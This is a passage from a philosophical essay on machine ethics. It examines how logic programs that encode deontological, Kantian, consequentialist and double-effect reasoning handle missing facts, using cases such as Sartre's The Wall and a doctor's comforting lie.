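The first four rules are T3's four sufficient sets. None of them applies to the bare sentence, so the program outputs a question. The last rule still uses negation as failure, but a failed proof now leads to a question instead of a verdict.

Alferes and colleagues describe an employer who hires candidates known to be qualified, rejects those known to be unqualified, and interviews the rest. In a longer example, a university evaluates its staff. Keith and Paul have many joint publications, so at least one of them must be a good researcher, but nobody knows which, so both go to further review. If Paul then turns out to be a bad researcher, he gets a negative evaluation and Keith, who has won a teaching award, gets a positive one.

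The same program still uses a default where its designers wanted one: it counts missing evidence of good research against a candidate. Mary has also won a teaching award, but her file has no evidence of good research, so she gets a negative evaluation at once. By the same rules, a good researcher with nothing on file about teaching would go to review so that the university could find out more.

### Sartre's *The Wall* as a logic program

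Icard and colleagues use the closed-world assumption in a much fuller model. In their version of Sartre's story, Falangists twice ask Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. Pablo first says "Madrid", which he correctly believes is false. Then he says "the cemetery", again meaning to mislead them, but by bad luck this is true. The Falangists find Ramon and kill him.

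The program has one list of facts for what Pablo believes and another for what is true. In both lists, the Falangists are murderers, are hostile to both men, and would find the family's house and the cemetery credible answers. The lists differ on where Ramon is and on whether the Falangists would find Madrid credible, which they would only according to Pablo's beliefs.

A set of causal rules determines what follows from each answer. If the Falangists find an answer credible, they search the place it names, and if Ramon is there, they kill him. If he isn't, they harm Pablo for lying, unless Pablo has escaped, which he can do while they search Madrid. A killing has a utility of −4 and harm to Pablo has a utility of −3.

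| Pablo's answer | What Pablo expects | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Family's house | Ramon dies (−4) | Pablo is harmed (−3) |
| Cemetery | Pablo is harmed (−3) | Ramon dies (−4) |
| Madrid, followed by an escape | nobody is harmed (0) | no search of Madrid, so no chance to escape |

The program then evaluates Pablo's decisions under five theories. Deontologism forbids every answer, because a lie breaks its maxim against lying and the honest answer breaks its maxim against enabling a killing. The program also gives Pablo the option of staying silent, which breaks neither maxim.

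Icard and colleagues use the name principialism for two theories that follow Benjamin Constant. Both forbid enabling a killing and treat honesty as a duty with exceptions. One excuses a lie to a listener who doesn't deserve the truth, such as a murderer. The other excuses a lie if the speaker expects the truth to have worse consequences than the lie. Both permit Pablo's two lies.

The consequentialist theories permit whatever has the highest total utility. If the total is the one Pablo expects, the only permissible decision is to say "Madrid" and then escape. If it is the actual total, "Madrid" is permissible and "the cemetery" isn't. (Icard and colleagues also judge each answer by itself, leaving out silence and escape, and in that comparison the theory based on expected outcomes permits both lies.)

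| Theory | Madrid | Cemetery | What the theory uses | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | forbidden | forbidden | the speaker's belief in the statement; whether the speaker predicts a killing | local |
| Principialism, undeserving listener | permitted | permitted | the same, and whether the listener is a murderer | local |
| Principialism, harmful truth | permitted | permitted | the same as deontologism, and the expected outcomes of lying and of honesty | global |
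| Consequentialism, expected | permitted, with the escape | forbidden | the expected outcome of every option | global |
| Consequentialism, actual | permitted | forbidden | the actual outcome of every option | global |

A local evaluation considers only a decision and its consequences, while a global one compares the decision with what else the agent could have done. For a global theory, a description can therefore also be incomplete because it omits an option. For example, if the description doesn't mention Madrid as a possible answer, "the cemetery" becomes one of the best decisions by Pablo's expectations, so the consequentialist theory that uses those expectations permits it. Deontologism forbids it whether or not Madrid is mentioned. A good missing-facts report for a global theory would sometimes have to include the question of what else the agent could do. The program omits this question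 because it assumes that its list of options is complete.

The table omits motive because the formal rules have no separate entry for it. Icard and colleagues discuss whether a speaker means to protect or to harm, but the rules use a predicted killing in place of a harmful motive. In the doctor's case, the rules would have no entry for *m*, the aim of hiding a medical mistake.

### How an omission changes the verdict

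Applying the Kantian maxim against enabling a killing requires a prediction about consequences. Suppose whoever enters Pablo's beliefs forgets that the Falangists would find the family's house a credible answer. The program then treats this answer as not credible and predicts no search and no killing. As a result, Deontologism wrongly permits Pablo to reveal what he believes is Ramon's hiding place.

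The rule about lying has the same problem. A statement counts as dishonest if the speaker's list of beliefs doesn't support it. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported content therefore counts as false, not unknown, and that the model can't represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its negation. If we enter the doctor's statement without saying what the doctor believes about the husband's death, the doctor is classified as a liar and deontologism forbids the statement. The two-rule program for T1 permitted it. Both programs apply an absolute ban on lying, but they give opposite verdicts on the same sentence, and neither requests information about *b*.

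Icard and colleagues also describe two variants of the story, each changing one kind of fact and no rules. In one, the Falangists really would find Madrid credible, so they go there and Pablo escapes. The actual total for "Madrid" followed by an escape is now 0, but Pablo's expectations are the same as before. Both forms of principialism still permit either lie, and consequentialism with expected outcomes favours "Madrid", as it already did in the original story. Icard and colleagues nevertheless present this variant as the point where the theories diverge.

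In the other variant, Pablo talks to a good friend who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Pablo says that Ramon is at the cemetery. The form of principialism that excuses lies to undeserving listeners now forbids the lie. The other form still permits it, because Pablo expects the truth to do more harm. Deontologism still forbids it.

To make this variant, Icard and colleagues delete the entries that identify the listener as a murderer. Someone describing the original story carelessly could leave out the same entries. The program can't distinguish a friend who is known not to be a murderer from a stranger nobody has asked about, and in both cases the theory of undeserving listeners forbids the lie.

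### Programs that list hypotheses

Luís Moniz Pereira and his colleagues have written moral logic programs that leave some facts unspecified. The programs use abduction, searching for hypotheses that would explain an observation or support a conclusion. The facts they can use as hypotheses are called abducibles, and a program may assume each one to be true or false.

Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, explain the method with a library. The library is closed at weekends, and also on weekdays if the librarians are on strike. A museum in the same city closes only for special visits. Asked why the library is closed, the program gives two explanations:

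- it is the weekend;
- it is not the weekend, and there is a strike.

It doesn't mention special visits, because they are irrelevant to the library. A missing-facts report should also leave out irrelevant facts.

Such a program could produce the report with two queries:

1. Ask for every explanation of "forbidden" that is consistent with the known facts.
2. Do the same for "permitted".
3. If only one verdict has explanations, return it.
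4. If both have explanations, collect the open facts that appear in them.

For T3 and the bare sentence, the explanations are the four sufficient sets, so the procedure correctly reports {*b*, *m*, *c*}. If the text states that the doctor lies to hide a mistake, no explanation for "permitted" remains, and the procedure returns "forbidden".

The list may include unnecessary facts. In the library example, a strike closes the library on any day, so the second explanation doesn't need "not the weekend". The missing-facts algorithm from the previous section can check each fact and remove any that make no difference.

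Existing programs don't report that they need more information, and some choose among hypotheses that give different answers. *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* gives the example of a forest fire after lightning. Either there was only a storm, or there was also a barbecue that would have started the fire anyway. "Without the lightning, there would have been no fire" is true on the first hypothesis and false on the second. The program has found the fact that decides the question, but it doesn't ask whether there was a barbecue. It chooses one hypothesis by a rule of preference, such as assuming as few events as possible. This matters morally because Pereira and Saptawijaya use similar "what if" questions to determine whether a harm was a means to a goal or a side effect.

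Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, come closer to a program that asks. A man has died after falling from a bridge, and a jury has to decide whether Ian pushed him intentionally. Nobody saw what happened. Ian may have bumped into him by accident, which is more likely if Ian was running or the bridge was slippery. The program uses these probabilities that the push was intentional:

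| | Bridge not slippery | Bridge slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Ian not running | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Ian running | 0.55 | 0.05 |

It returns "guilty" above 0.95 and "not guilty" below 0.6. Before any evidence comes in, the probability that Ian was running is 0.4. The probability that the bridge was slippery is also 0.4, and the two are independent.

If the jury learns only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability of an intentional push is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.80 (Han and colleagues give 0.79). The program returns no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence. The program doesn't specify which evidence, but the table shows that the jury should find out whether Ian was running, since it would acquit him if he was and convict him if he wasn't.

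With no evidence, however, the average over all four cases is about 0.597, just below 0.6, so the program acquits Ian. The verdict isn't settled, since he would be guilty if he wasn't running and the bridge wasn't slippery. If the jury then learns that the bridge wasn't slippery, the program withholds judgment instead.

Probabilities can also hide how a program fills a gap. In the same paper's version of the trolley problem, the five people on the main track might get off in time, so each has a 0.64 probability of dying if nobody diverts the trolley. The program multiplies five deaths by the probability that all five die, 5 × 0.64⁵, and gets about 0.54. This is less than the one death on the side track, so the program ranks not diverting the trolley as better. But the expected number of deaths on the main track is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. The program has an entry only for the death of all five, so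 it treats an outcome in which four people die as if nobody died.

### People who supply a missing victim

People may fill gaps in the opposite direction from the closed-world assumption. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts into equations a psychological theory that Kurt Gray and his collaborators developed. According to this theory, people judge every moral case by fitting it to a template with two roles, an agent who intentionally causes harm and a victim who suffers it. The perceived wrongness of an act is

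$$W = k(A \times P \times H)^\alpha,$$

where $A$ is how intentional the agent seems, $P$ is how vulnerable the victim seems, and $H$ is how far the action seems to cause harm. The weight $k$ depends on the kind of act, and the exponent $\alpha$ reflects how sensitive a culture is to wrongdoing.

If there is no victim, $P$ is zero and so is $W$. An act without a victim therefore can't seem wrong until somebody supplies one. Varshney calls this step the completion operator. It takes a partial observation and returns both an agent and a victim. People who see a harmful act with no identifiable victim may decide that the victim is society or the environment. When they see suffering with no obvious cause, they may blame the government or, failing that, God or fate.

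Suppose the doctor tells a comforting lie that nobody ever discovers. A closed-world program that finds no victim in the description would assume there isn't one. Someone who behaves as the theory predicts might instead decide that the lie damages patients' trust in doctors. Neither has checked whether anyone was harmed. Varshney doesn't test the theory and refers readers to publications by Gray and his collaborators for the evidence.

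### When a default is reasonable

Asking about everything would be tedious, and some defaults are reasonable. One good reason for a default is that the person describing the case would have mentioned the fact if it were true. In the textbook section on artint.info, the example is a holiday resort. If the resort were on a beach, its description would include that fact, so an agent can assume that it isn't.

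Similarly, a neutral narrator who knew that the doctor was lying would probably have written "lies", so it's reasonable to treat *b* as false. It's less reasonable if the description comes from the doctor, who has a motive for leaving the lie out. The argument doesn't work at all for *c*, because hardly anyone mentions that a remark had the best available consequences.

Whether a default is reasonable can also depend on what happens if it's wrong. Alferes and colleagues mention a driver at a railway crossing. A rule to drive on unless a train is known to be coming would send the driver across without looking. Looking takes little effort and a mistake could be fatal, so the driver should look first. A court, by contrast, may acquit when the evidence is incomplete because it considers convicting an innocent person the worse mistake. The court has adopted this moral principle openly. A programmer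 who writes "forbidden if *b*" instead of "forbidden if not *s*" has also adopted a principle, that speakers deserve the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing.

Defaults can also disable a safeguard. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes a proposal for agents that stop and ask a human for guidance when their automated reasoning fails. This safeguard works only if a missing fact makes the reasoning fail. Under the closed-world assumption, the reasoning succeeds despite the missing fact, so the agent doesn't ask.

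A program can keep a default and still disclose it, for example by returning "permitted, assuming that the doctor believes the statement". It needs to list only the assumptions about facts that would appear in a missing-facts report. For T1 and the bare sentence, the only such fact is *b*.

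## Bans and Kant's test: what they need to know before they answer

To apply a plain ban on lying, we need only one fact that is missing from the doctor's sentence, namely *b*, whether the doctor believes that the statement is false. A utilitarian calculation requires far more facts, which is probably why Kantian ethics seems to answer directly. But Kant also tested the principles on which people act, and applying his test requires facts that a ban doesn't.

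### Kant against Constant

An absolute ban forbids a kind of act however much good the act would do. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* quotes Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's observation that utilitarianism also forbids something absolutely, failing to maximise utility, but that whether an act does that depends on the agent's alternatives. They contrast this with Kant and the Catholic tradition, where an act's alternatives don't affect whether it is of the forbidden kind. Someone who applies such a ban therefore doesn't need to list the options or forecast the results of each.

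Lee-Stronach gives the example of torturing an innocent child to secure society's future happiness. Some people would want to know how much torture this involves and how many people would benefit. Others would find those questions repugnant, because no answer could make the torture permissible.

Kant took a similar position on lying in 1797. Benjamin Constant had objected to the principle that lying is always wrong, using the case of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. According to the University of Oslo's *Kant and the supposed right to lie*, Kant replied that one must answer truthfully if asked, even when only a lie could save a friend. Timmermann calls the duty not to lie Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. If Kant is right, a missing-facts report about a lie should not include *c*.

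Kant's argument still depends on a claim about effects, that lying, or a right to lie, would undermine contracts and so wrong humanity in general. Cambridge University Press' *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (2025) treats Kant's essay as philosophy of law, not ethics, and finds this argument badly inadequate. On that reading, we can learn little from the essay about how Kant's moral test would handle the case.

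Even the strictest ban on lying depends on what the speaker believes. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe John, who tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but accidentally tells her the truth because he is misinformed. They expect a Kantian to condemn what John did. So to judge him, we would need to know what he believed and intended, as well as what he said and which route is shortest.

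The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, as one that rational agents must follow whatever they happen to desire. Being unconditional in this sense doesn't mean that anyone can apply the principle without knowing what the agent is doing, though the word "unconditional" may add to the impression that Kantians need no facts.

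### The universal-law test, step by step

Kant's first version of the categorical imperative, the formula of universal law, permits people to act only on maxims that they can will as laws for everyone. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, usually written as an act, its circumstances and its purpose. The test has four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it.
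3. Check whether the maxim still makes sense in that world. If it doesn't, there is a contradiction in conception.
4. Check whether a rational agent could will such a world. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction in step 3. Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* distinguishes three interpretations. In the logical interpretation, the act becomes impossible. If everyone made false promises, for example, the practice of promising would no longer exist, so nobody could make a false promise. In the teleological interpretation, the imagined world conflicts with a natural purpose of rational agents, such as happiness. In the practical interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, the act would no longer achieve its purpose.

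The interpretation affects which facts matter. The logical interpretation has trouble with murder, because people can kill each other whatever conventions they have. The practical interpretation can handle murder, but only with information about how people would react if murder were the usual way to get what the murderer wants.

Olson's main example shows how the proof uses such information. Karli wants money to travel and considers promising Jan to repay a loan that she doesn't intend to repay. Besides the logic, the proof has three premises about Karli's world:

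- somebody else also wants money to travel;
- a promise to repay brings in the money only if the lender believes it;
- lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe them, and Karli's promise couldn't get her the money. Yet by acting on her maxim she treats the promise as a way to get it. She therefore wills that her promise both is and isn't an effective means, which is a contradiction in conception.

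The third premise is too strong because it implies that a single false promise anywhere would end belief in all promises. Karli's own false promise would be enough, so the contradiction follows from her maxim before we imagine anyone else acting on it, and step 2 is unnecessary. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. A realistic premise would have to specify how many false promises lenders tolerate before they stop lending, and someone would have to find that out.

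Testing for a contradiction in the will requires more general facts. Suppose Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has more leisure. Olson's proof uses the premises that everyone wants leisure and that every agent needs help to stay alive, for example as an infant or when ill. In a world without help, Karli would be dead and couldn't will anything. These premises are about human beings in general, so a description of Karli's situation doesn't have to include them.

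| Step | What someone must know | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| State the maxim | the agent's beliefs, purpose and circumstances | Does the doctor believe the statement? Is the aim to comfort the widow or to hide a mistake? |
| Imagine everyone acting on it | how often people are in those circumstances with that purpose | How often do doctors have a painful death or a mistake to report? |
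| Look for a contradiction in conception | how others would respond, and whether the purpose would survive | Would families still believe doctors? |
| Look for a contradiction in the will | what every rational agent needs | Do doctors themselves depend on honest medicine? |

### Two maxims for the doctor

Suppose the husband died in pain and the doctor knows it. The same words could come from either of these maxims:

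- **Comfort:** "When a patient has died in pain, I will tell the family that he died without pain, to comfort them."
- **Cover-up:** "When a patient has died because of my mistake, I will tell the family that he died without pain, so that they don't find out."

If every doctor acted on the comfort maxim, families would hear the same sentence after painful and painless deaths. Let $r$ be the share of deaths that are painful. A family that knows about the practice, and has no other evidence, should then believe the sentence with probability

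$$1 - r.$$

If 60% of deaths are painful, the sentence is only 40% credible and can't offer much comfort, but if 2% are painful, it is 98% credible and comforts families almost as well as before. So whether the maxim defeats its own purpose depends on how many deaths are painful, whether families would find out about the practice, and whether they must believe the sentence to be comforted by it. Some widows may value the kindness even if they doubt what they were told.

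The result for the cover-up maxim depends mainly on how families and hospitals would respond. If doctors always hid their mistakes, families might stop relying on the treating doctor's account and ask for an independent post-mortem. The lie would then hide nothing, and the maxim would fail. But if mistakes were so rare that nobody checked, there would be no contradiction in conception under the practical interpretation.

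The next step of the test would be to consider whether a rational agent could will a world in which doctors conceal every error. Perhaps none could, because doctors fall ill too and need a profession that learns from its errors. But this argument requires the premise that doctors tend to repeat mistakes they have concealed.

A Kantian who has only the sentence about the doctor and the widow therefore can't complete the first step. If the doctor sincerely believes the statement, neither maxim is the right one to test. If the doctor is lying, the Kantian still needs to know the aim, because the two lies might get different verdicts. The test does not, however, depend on *c*, whether this statement to this widow has the best available consequences.

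The facts about the practice are the same for every case that involves the same maxim, so someone can investigate them once and then condemn the next cover-up as soon as they recognise it. This may be why a Kantian can seem to answer without any inquiry. A utilitarian with a well-tested rule of thumb has the same advantage.

### How programs obtain the facts

In an early proposal for automating Kant's test, Thomas Powers (2006) described three approaches, which Dyoub and colleagues summarise. He didn't implement any of them, and he left open where the facts would come from. A program could sort individual maxims into obligatory, permitted and forbidden, use commonsense reasoning to find contradictions, or build a coherent system of maxims and revise it as people revise their beliefs. With the last approach, the verdict on a maxim could depend on which other maxims the agent already accepts.

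In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a person supplies the premises about the world, and an omission can change the verdict. The logic counts a maxim as permissible if no contradiction follows from the listed facts. For example, if the list leaves out how other people's murders would affect Karli's plan to murder a rival for a job, the logic can't derive the contradiction and counts the murder as permissible. Olson's default, which forbids whatever the logic can't prove permissible, doesn't prevent this error because the logic treats failing to find a contradiction as proof that a maxim is permissible.

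Olson deals with some uncertain facts by assuming the worst. The proof about Karli and the job assumes that another person wants the job ahead of her, on the grounds that she can never be certain that nobody does. This gives a verdict without an inquiry, but only because we would nearly always expect the premise to be true.

In Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics*, a maxim includes the circumstances as well as the act and the purpose. The program counts a maxim as effective if its purpose is achieved exactly when the agent adopts it. It forbids any maxim that stops being effective when everybody adopts it.

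The program can distinguish lies from jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only a lie has a purpose that requires somebody to believe it. The proof assumes that if everyone says a particular false thing, nobody will believe it, so lies fail the test and jokes pass. For the doctor's comfort maxim, the program would need information on whether the widow has to believe the statement to feel comforted. It wouldn't need information on how common painful deaths are, because the proof already assumes that nobody would believe the statement if everyone said it.

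The program also permits lying to the murderer at the door, following an argument by Korsgaard. The murderer has to conceal his plans, so he assumes that the person who opens the door doesn't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would expect an honest answer, so the lie would still work and the maxim passes.

Korsgaard accepts that this argument doesn't apply to a murderer who announces what he intends to do, and she thinks the right response in that case is to refuse to answer. So a Kantian who follows her has to ask whether the murderer believes his plans are still secret, which isn't clear from Constant's example. The relevant facts therefore include what someone other than the agent believes.

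Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make the division of labour explicit. Ethics produces a "test proposition", and observation determines whether it is true. Let $C(a)$ be the agent's reasons for acting and $A(a)$ the act. The agent's plan passes their generalization principle if and only if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \land C(a) \land A(a)\big).$$

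Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that", $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that", and $C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)$ means that $x$ takes the reasons to justify the act. In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied.

In one example, someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would install security measures, and he could no longer get away with it. Kim and colleagues suggest checking this by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. In another example, an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. The test's result depends on whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens, which researchers could also investigate.

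A missing-facts report could usefully list a test proposition that nobody has checked yet, but the formula doesn't require the agent to check it. It requires only that the agent *can* rationally believe that the plan would survive, and someone who knows nothing about shops may have no reason to deny this. Ignorance then counts in favour of the act, whereas in Olson's proof about the job, ignorance about other people's ambitions counts against the act.

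### The formula of humanity

Another version of the categorical imperative requires people to treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. According to Formosa's *Dignity and Respect*, many people, including Kant, find this formula of humanity the most intuitively appealing version. People can apply it without imagining a world in which everyone does the same thing, so it might seem better suited to giving a direct answer.

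*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns that formulation into a working program. The program's input lists the available actions, the background conditions, the possible consequences and their causes, each action's goals, the people involved, and what affects whom for better or worse.

In this model, an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects the person negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means:

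- **Narrow:** the action, or something it brings about, affects the person and helps to cause one of the agent's goals.
- **Wide:** the action, or any direct consequence of it, affects the person.

Under Kant's test, an action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The narrow definition of "treated as a means" leaves out people who suffer only a side effect, while the wide one includes them.

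In one example, nobody is harmed. Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy, and he doesn't care whether Alice is happy. The program forbids this because Bob uses Alice as a means to Celia's happiness and none of his goals concerns Alice. If Alice's happiness is also one of his goals, the program permits the same gift with the same results. The verdict depends on Bob's goals, which he might not be sure of himself.

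To apply the model to the doctor, we assume that the widow's belief affects her and helps bring about the doctor's goal. We also assume that hiding the mistake is bad for her, perhaps because she loses a claim to compensation.

| The doctor's goals | Verdict with the narrow definition | Verdict with the wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| to comfort the widow | permitted | permitted |
| to hide a mistake | forbidden | forbidden |
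| both | forbidden | forbidden |
| none entered | permitted | forbidden |

The last row shows what happens if the person entering the case forgets the goals. Under the narrow definition, the widow can't be a means to a goal that isn't listed, so the program permits the statement. Under the wide one, she is affected but no listed goal benefits her, so the program forbids it. The program doesn't prompt for the doctor's goals in either case.

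The table doesn't mention *b*, so the verdicts would be the same for a doctor who sincerely says something true to distract from a mistake. A plain ban on lying depends on *b* and not on *m*, the aim of hiding a mistake, while this version of the formula of humanity depends on *m* instead. Two principles from Kant can therefore require different missing-facts reports about the same sentence.

Many Kantians would reject the first row, since a kind lie still prevents the widow from making up her own mind about what happened. The model doesn't include whether she would agree to how the doctor treats her. Lindner and Bentzen don't claim to have found the correct interpretation of Kant. Adding whether she would agree would bring the model closer to the usual understanding of respect, and would also mean finding out another fact.

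Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle, which has roots in the same formula, uses facts of this kind. Suppose a woman starts to cross the street to catch a bus without noticing an approaching car, and a bystander pulls her back. He uses force but doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross only if no car was coming. To reach this verdict, we have to know the conditions she attached to her plan. If she had seen the car and decided to run for it, the bystander's action would need a different defence.

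### Which description of the act counts

All these procedures start from a maxim or a list of goals that somebody has already written down. In 1958, Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that Kant's test is useless until we know which descriptions of an act are relevant to constructing its maxim. The doctor may be telling a lie, comforting a widow, protecting a hospital's reputation and ending a conversation all at once. A universal practice of ending conversations wouldn't defeat itself.

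The formal versions have the same problem. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Karli's murder of Jan can also be described as destroying a collection of cells, and under that description it might pass the test. *Automated Kantian Ethics* gives the example of a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. If only people called John Doe told such lies, others would still trust most of what they heard, and the lie would work. Anyone could get permission by adding enough irrelevant detail. Olson's logic avoids this by leaving all circumstances out of maxims, including those that matter.

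More information about the case doesn't settle which facts belong in the maxim. A full description contains every fact about the doctor, including the doctor's name, and any of them could go in the maxim. The missing-facts test assumes that a theory gives a verdict for every full description. If Anscombe is right, Kant's test doesn't do so until someone adds a rule for choosing the maxim's facts.

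O'Neill replies that a maxim is the principle on which the agent actually acts, not just any true description of what the agent does. John Doe's name doesn't belong in his maxim, because he would tell the same lie if he had another name. Similarly, Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. The thief's plan therefore refers to an item on display, not a watch, since he would have taken any item he wanted.

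This makes the choice of description a question of fact. We could ask whether the doctor would have said the same thing after a painful death that involved no mistake. If so, the comfort maxim is probably the right one to test. But people often deceive themselves about their motives, so even an honest doctor may give the wrong answer. And under O'Neill's reply, the occasional eccentric who really thinks his name entitles him to lie would be tested on that maxim, which passes.

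Barbara Herman's reply starts before the test, with how people come to see a situation. In her view, moral education teaches us "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features of a situation that require moral attention, such as deception, injury or need. A doctor with a normal upbringing notices that the comforting words would deceive the widow, and can't leave this out of the maxim. The name John Doe isn't salient, even if John Doe thinks it is.

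A program could treat such rules as a list of fields to fill in before the test begins, which would make it much clearer which missing facts to report. But much of the moral reasoning would then happen before anyone applies the universal-law test. If the rules already mark deception as a problem, there is less for the test to show. Olson refers to both O'Neill and Herman and accepts that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

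I think Anscombe's objection does less damage to Kantian ethics as a whole than to the idea that it gives immediate answers. Before answering, we have to find out the agent's real principle if we accept O'Neill's reply, or check a list of salient features if we accept Herman's.

### Duties that leave room for choice

Kant's theory does make some questions unnecessary. Its perfect duties require or forbid particular actions, while its imperfect duties require people to adopt an end, such as the welfare of others, and leave them some choice about how and when to pursue it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* derives perfect duties from contradictions in conception and imperfect duties from contradictions in the will. Karli must never make the false promise, but she only has to help someone at some time.

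Suppose a colleague asks the doctor to help him move house on Saturday, and the doctor refuses. A Kantian needs to know whether the doctor refuses on a maxim of never helping anyone. If the doctor often helps others, refusing and agreeing are both permissible. The Kantian doesn't need to know how much furniture there is or what else the doctor would do on Saturday. A calculating utilitarian does, because those facts affect which option does the most good.

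The theory leaves the decision to the doctor even when every fact is known, so a procedure that kept asking for more information would misrepresent the duty. This is different from a tie, since one way of spending the afternoon may be far better than the other.

This freedom is hard to preserve in a program. Lindner and Bentzen consider Bob, who could save Alice from drowning but doesn't want to. Their version of the formula of humanity permits him to walk away, because he isn't using her for anything. To avoid this result, they add a "meritorious principle": among the permissible actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most people.

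The principle now requires Bob to rescue Alice, but it also restricts how the doctor may spend a Saturday afternoon. If the doctor could either help one colleague or visit two lonely patients, the program requires the visit. The doctor is free to choose only if the options benefit the same number of people. Applying the principle requires a list of all the permissible options and the number of people each is meant to benefit. A consequentialist needs much the same information, though the count here is based on the actions' goals rather than their actual results.

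Lindner and Bentzen also describe a case that their program can't handle. Bob could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents, but in the model, enjoying life and making art both have goals that benefit Bob, so neither principle favours art. More facts about Bob's talent wouldn't change this, because the model has no principle that would use them.

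### When it is uncertain whether a ban applies

Absolute bans raise a further difficulty when nobody can find out whether an act falls under them. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he didn't commit, but a judge is almost never certain that a defendant is guilty. Suppose all the evidence is in and there is a 1% chance that the defendant is innocent. A procedure that can report missing facts would correctly report that it needs to know whether he is innocent, but the judge would still have to decide without knowing.

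Lee-Stronach discusses three rules that an absolutist might use in such cases. One forbids any act that has some chance of violating the ban, so an act is allowed only if every possible completion is free of violations. This rule would close the courts and forbid almost everything else, since nearly any act might violate some ban.

Another rule permits an act unless it is certain to violate the ban. Since we are hardly ever certain, the ban would almost never apply.

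The obvious compromise is a threshold. Suppose the rule forbids a conviction if the chance of punishing an innocent person is above 5%. The judge may then convict at 1%. But if there are $n$ such cases and the errors are independent, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

The chance of convicting at least one innocent person is about 4.9% for five cases and 5.9% for six. The rule permits each of the six convictions but forbids all six together. To get an answer from the rule, the judge would have to know whether the convictions count as one act or six, and no further evidence about the defendants could settle that.

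*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces this criticism through several decades. Shelly Kagan argued in 1991 that deontologists must object to all risks, to none, or to those above some arbitrary threshold, and Jackson and Smith refined the argument in 2006. Critics conclude that absolutist theories should be rejected because they can't guide people who face uncertainty.

Lee-Stronach proves that part of the criticism is right. Consider theories on which an act is forbidden because of its own features, including the probabilities of its outcomes, whatever the alternatives are. No such theory can meet all four of these conditions:

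- it gives a verdict on every risky act;
- it forbids some acts that aren't certain to violate a ban;
- it permits some acts that might violate one;
- it gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts.

To meet the first three conditions, the theory needs some kind of threshold. Small permissible risks can then add up to a forbidden one. This violates the last condition if the series of acts is morally equivalent to a single act with the same total risk.

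An absolutist can deny that six separate trials, each with its own evidence, are morally equivalent to one decision that carries a 5.9% risk. This is fairly plausible for trials, because each defendant has a right to a separate hearing. It is less convincing when someone divides one dangerous project into small steps to stay below the threshold.

Lee-Stronach's own defence relies on the fact that a ban can rule out trading rights against benefits and still depend on what the alternatives are. For example, it might forbid any option that carries more risk of wrongdoing than necessary, however much good that option would do. The judge would then compare a conviction with an acquittal or a retrial, but no amount of public satisfaction could justify an unnecessary risk to an innocent person.

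This seems to me the better reply, but it gives up much of what made the direct answer possible. According to Jackson and Smith, Kant's bans were distinctive because they didn't depend on the alternatives. The judge now needs a list of options and an estimate of the risk of wrongdoing for each.

A ban may not give anyone a reason to look for the missing fact. Holly Smith argued in 2014 that deontologists' own principles can't require them to gather more information before acting. Read literally, a ban on knowingly punishing the innocent makes it safer for a judge not to open a new DNA report, because a judge who doesn't know that the defendant is innocent can't knowingly punish an innocent man.

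Lee-Stronach answers Smith with a deontic version of the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing. A judge who cares about not punishing the innocent, and not just about not punishing them knowingly, has a clear reason to open the report, because it could prevent a wrongful conviction.

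## Double effect: a principle that must ask about intentions and causes

Under the doctrine of double effect, verdicts depend on what the agent intends and on how the harm and the benefit are causally connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life, doesn't intend to kill, and uses no more force than he needs. Someone who hears only that a man killed his attacker can't apply this principle.

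### Four conditions and four questions

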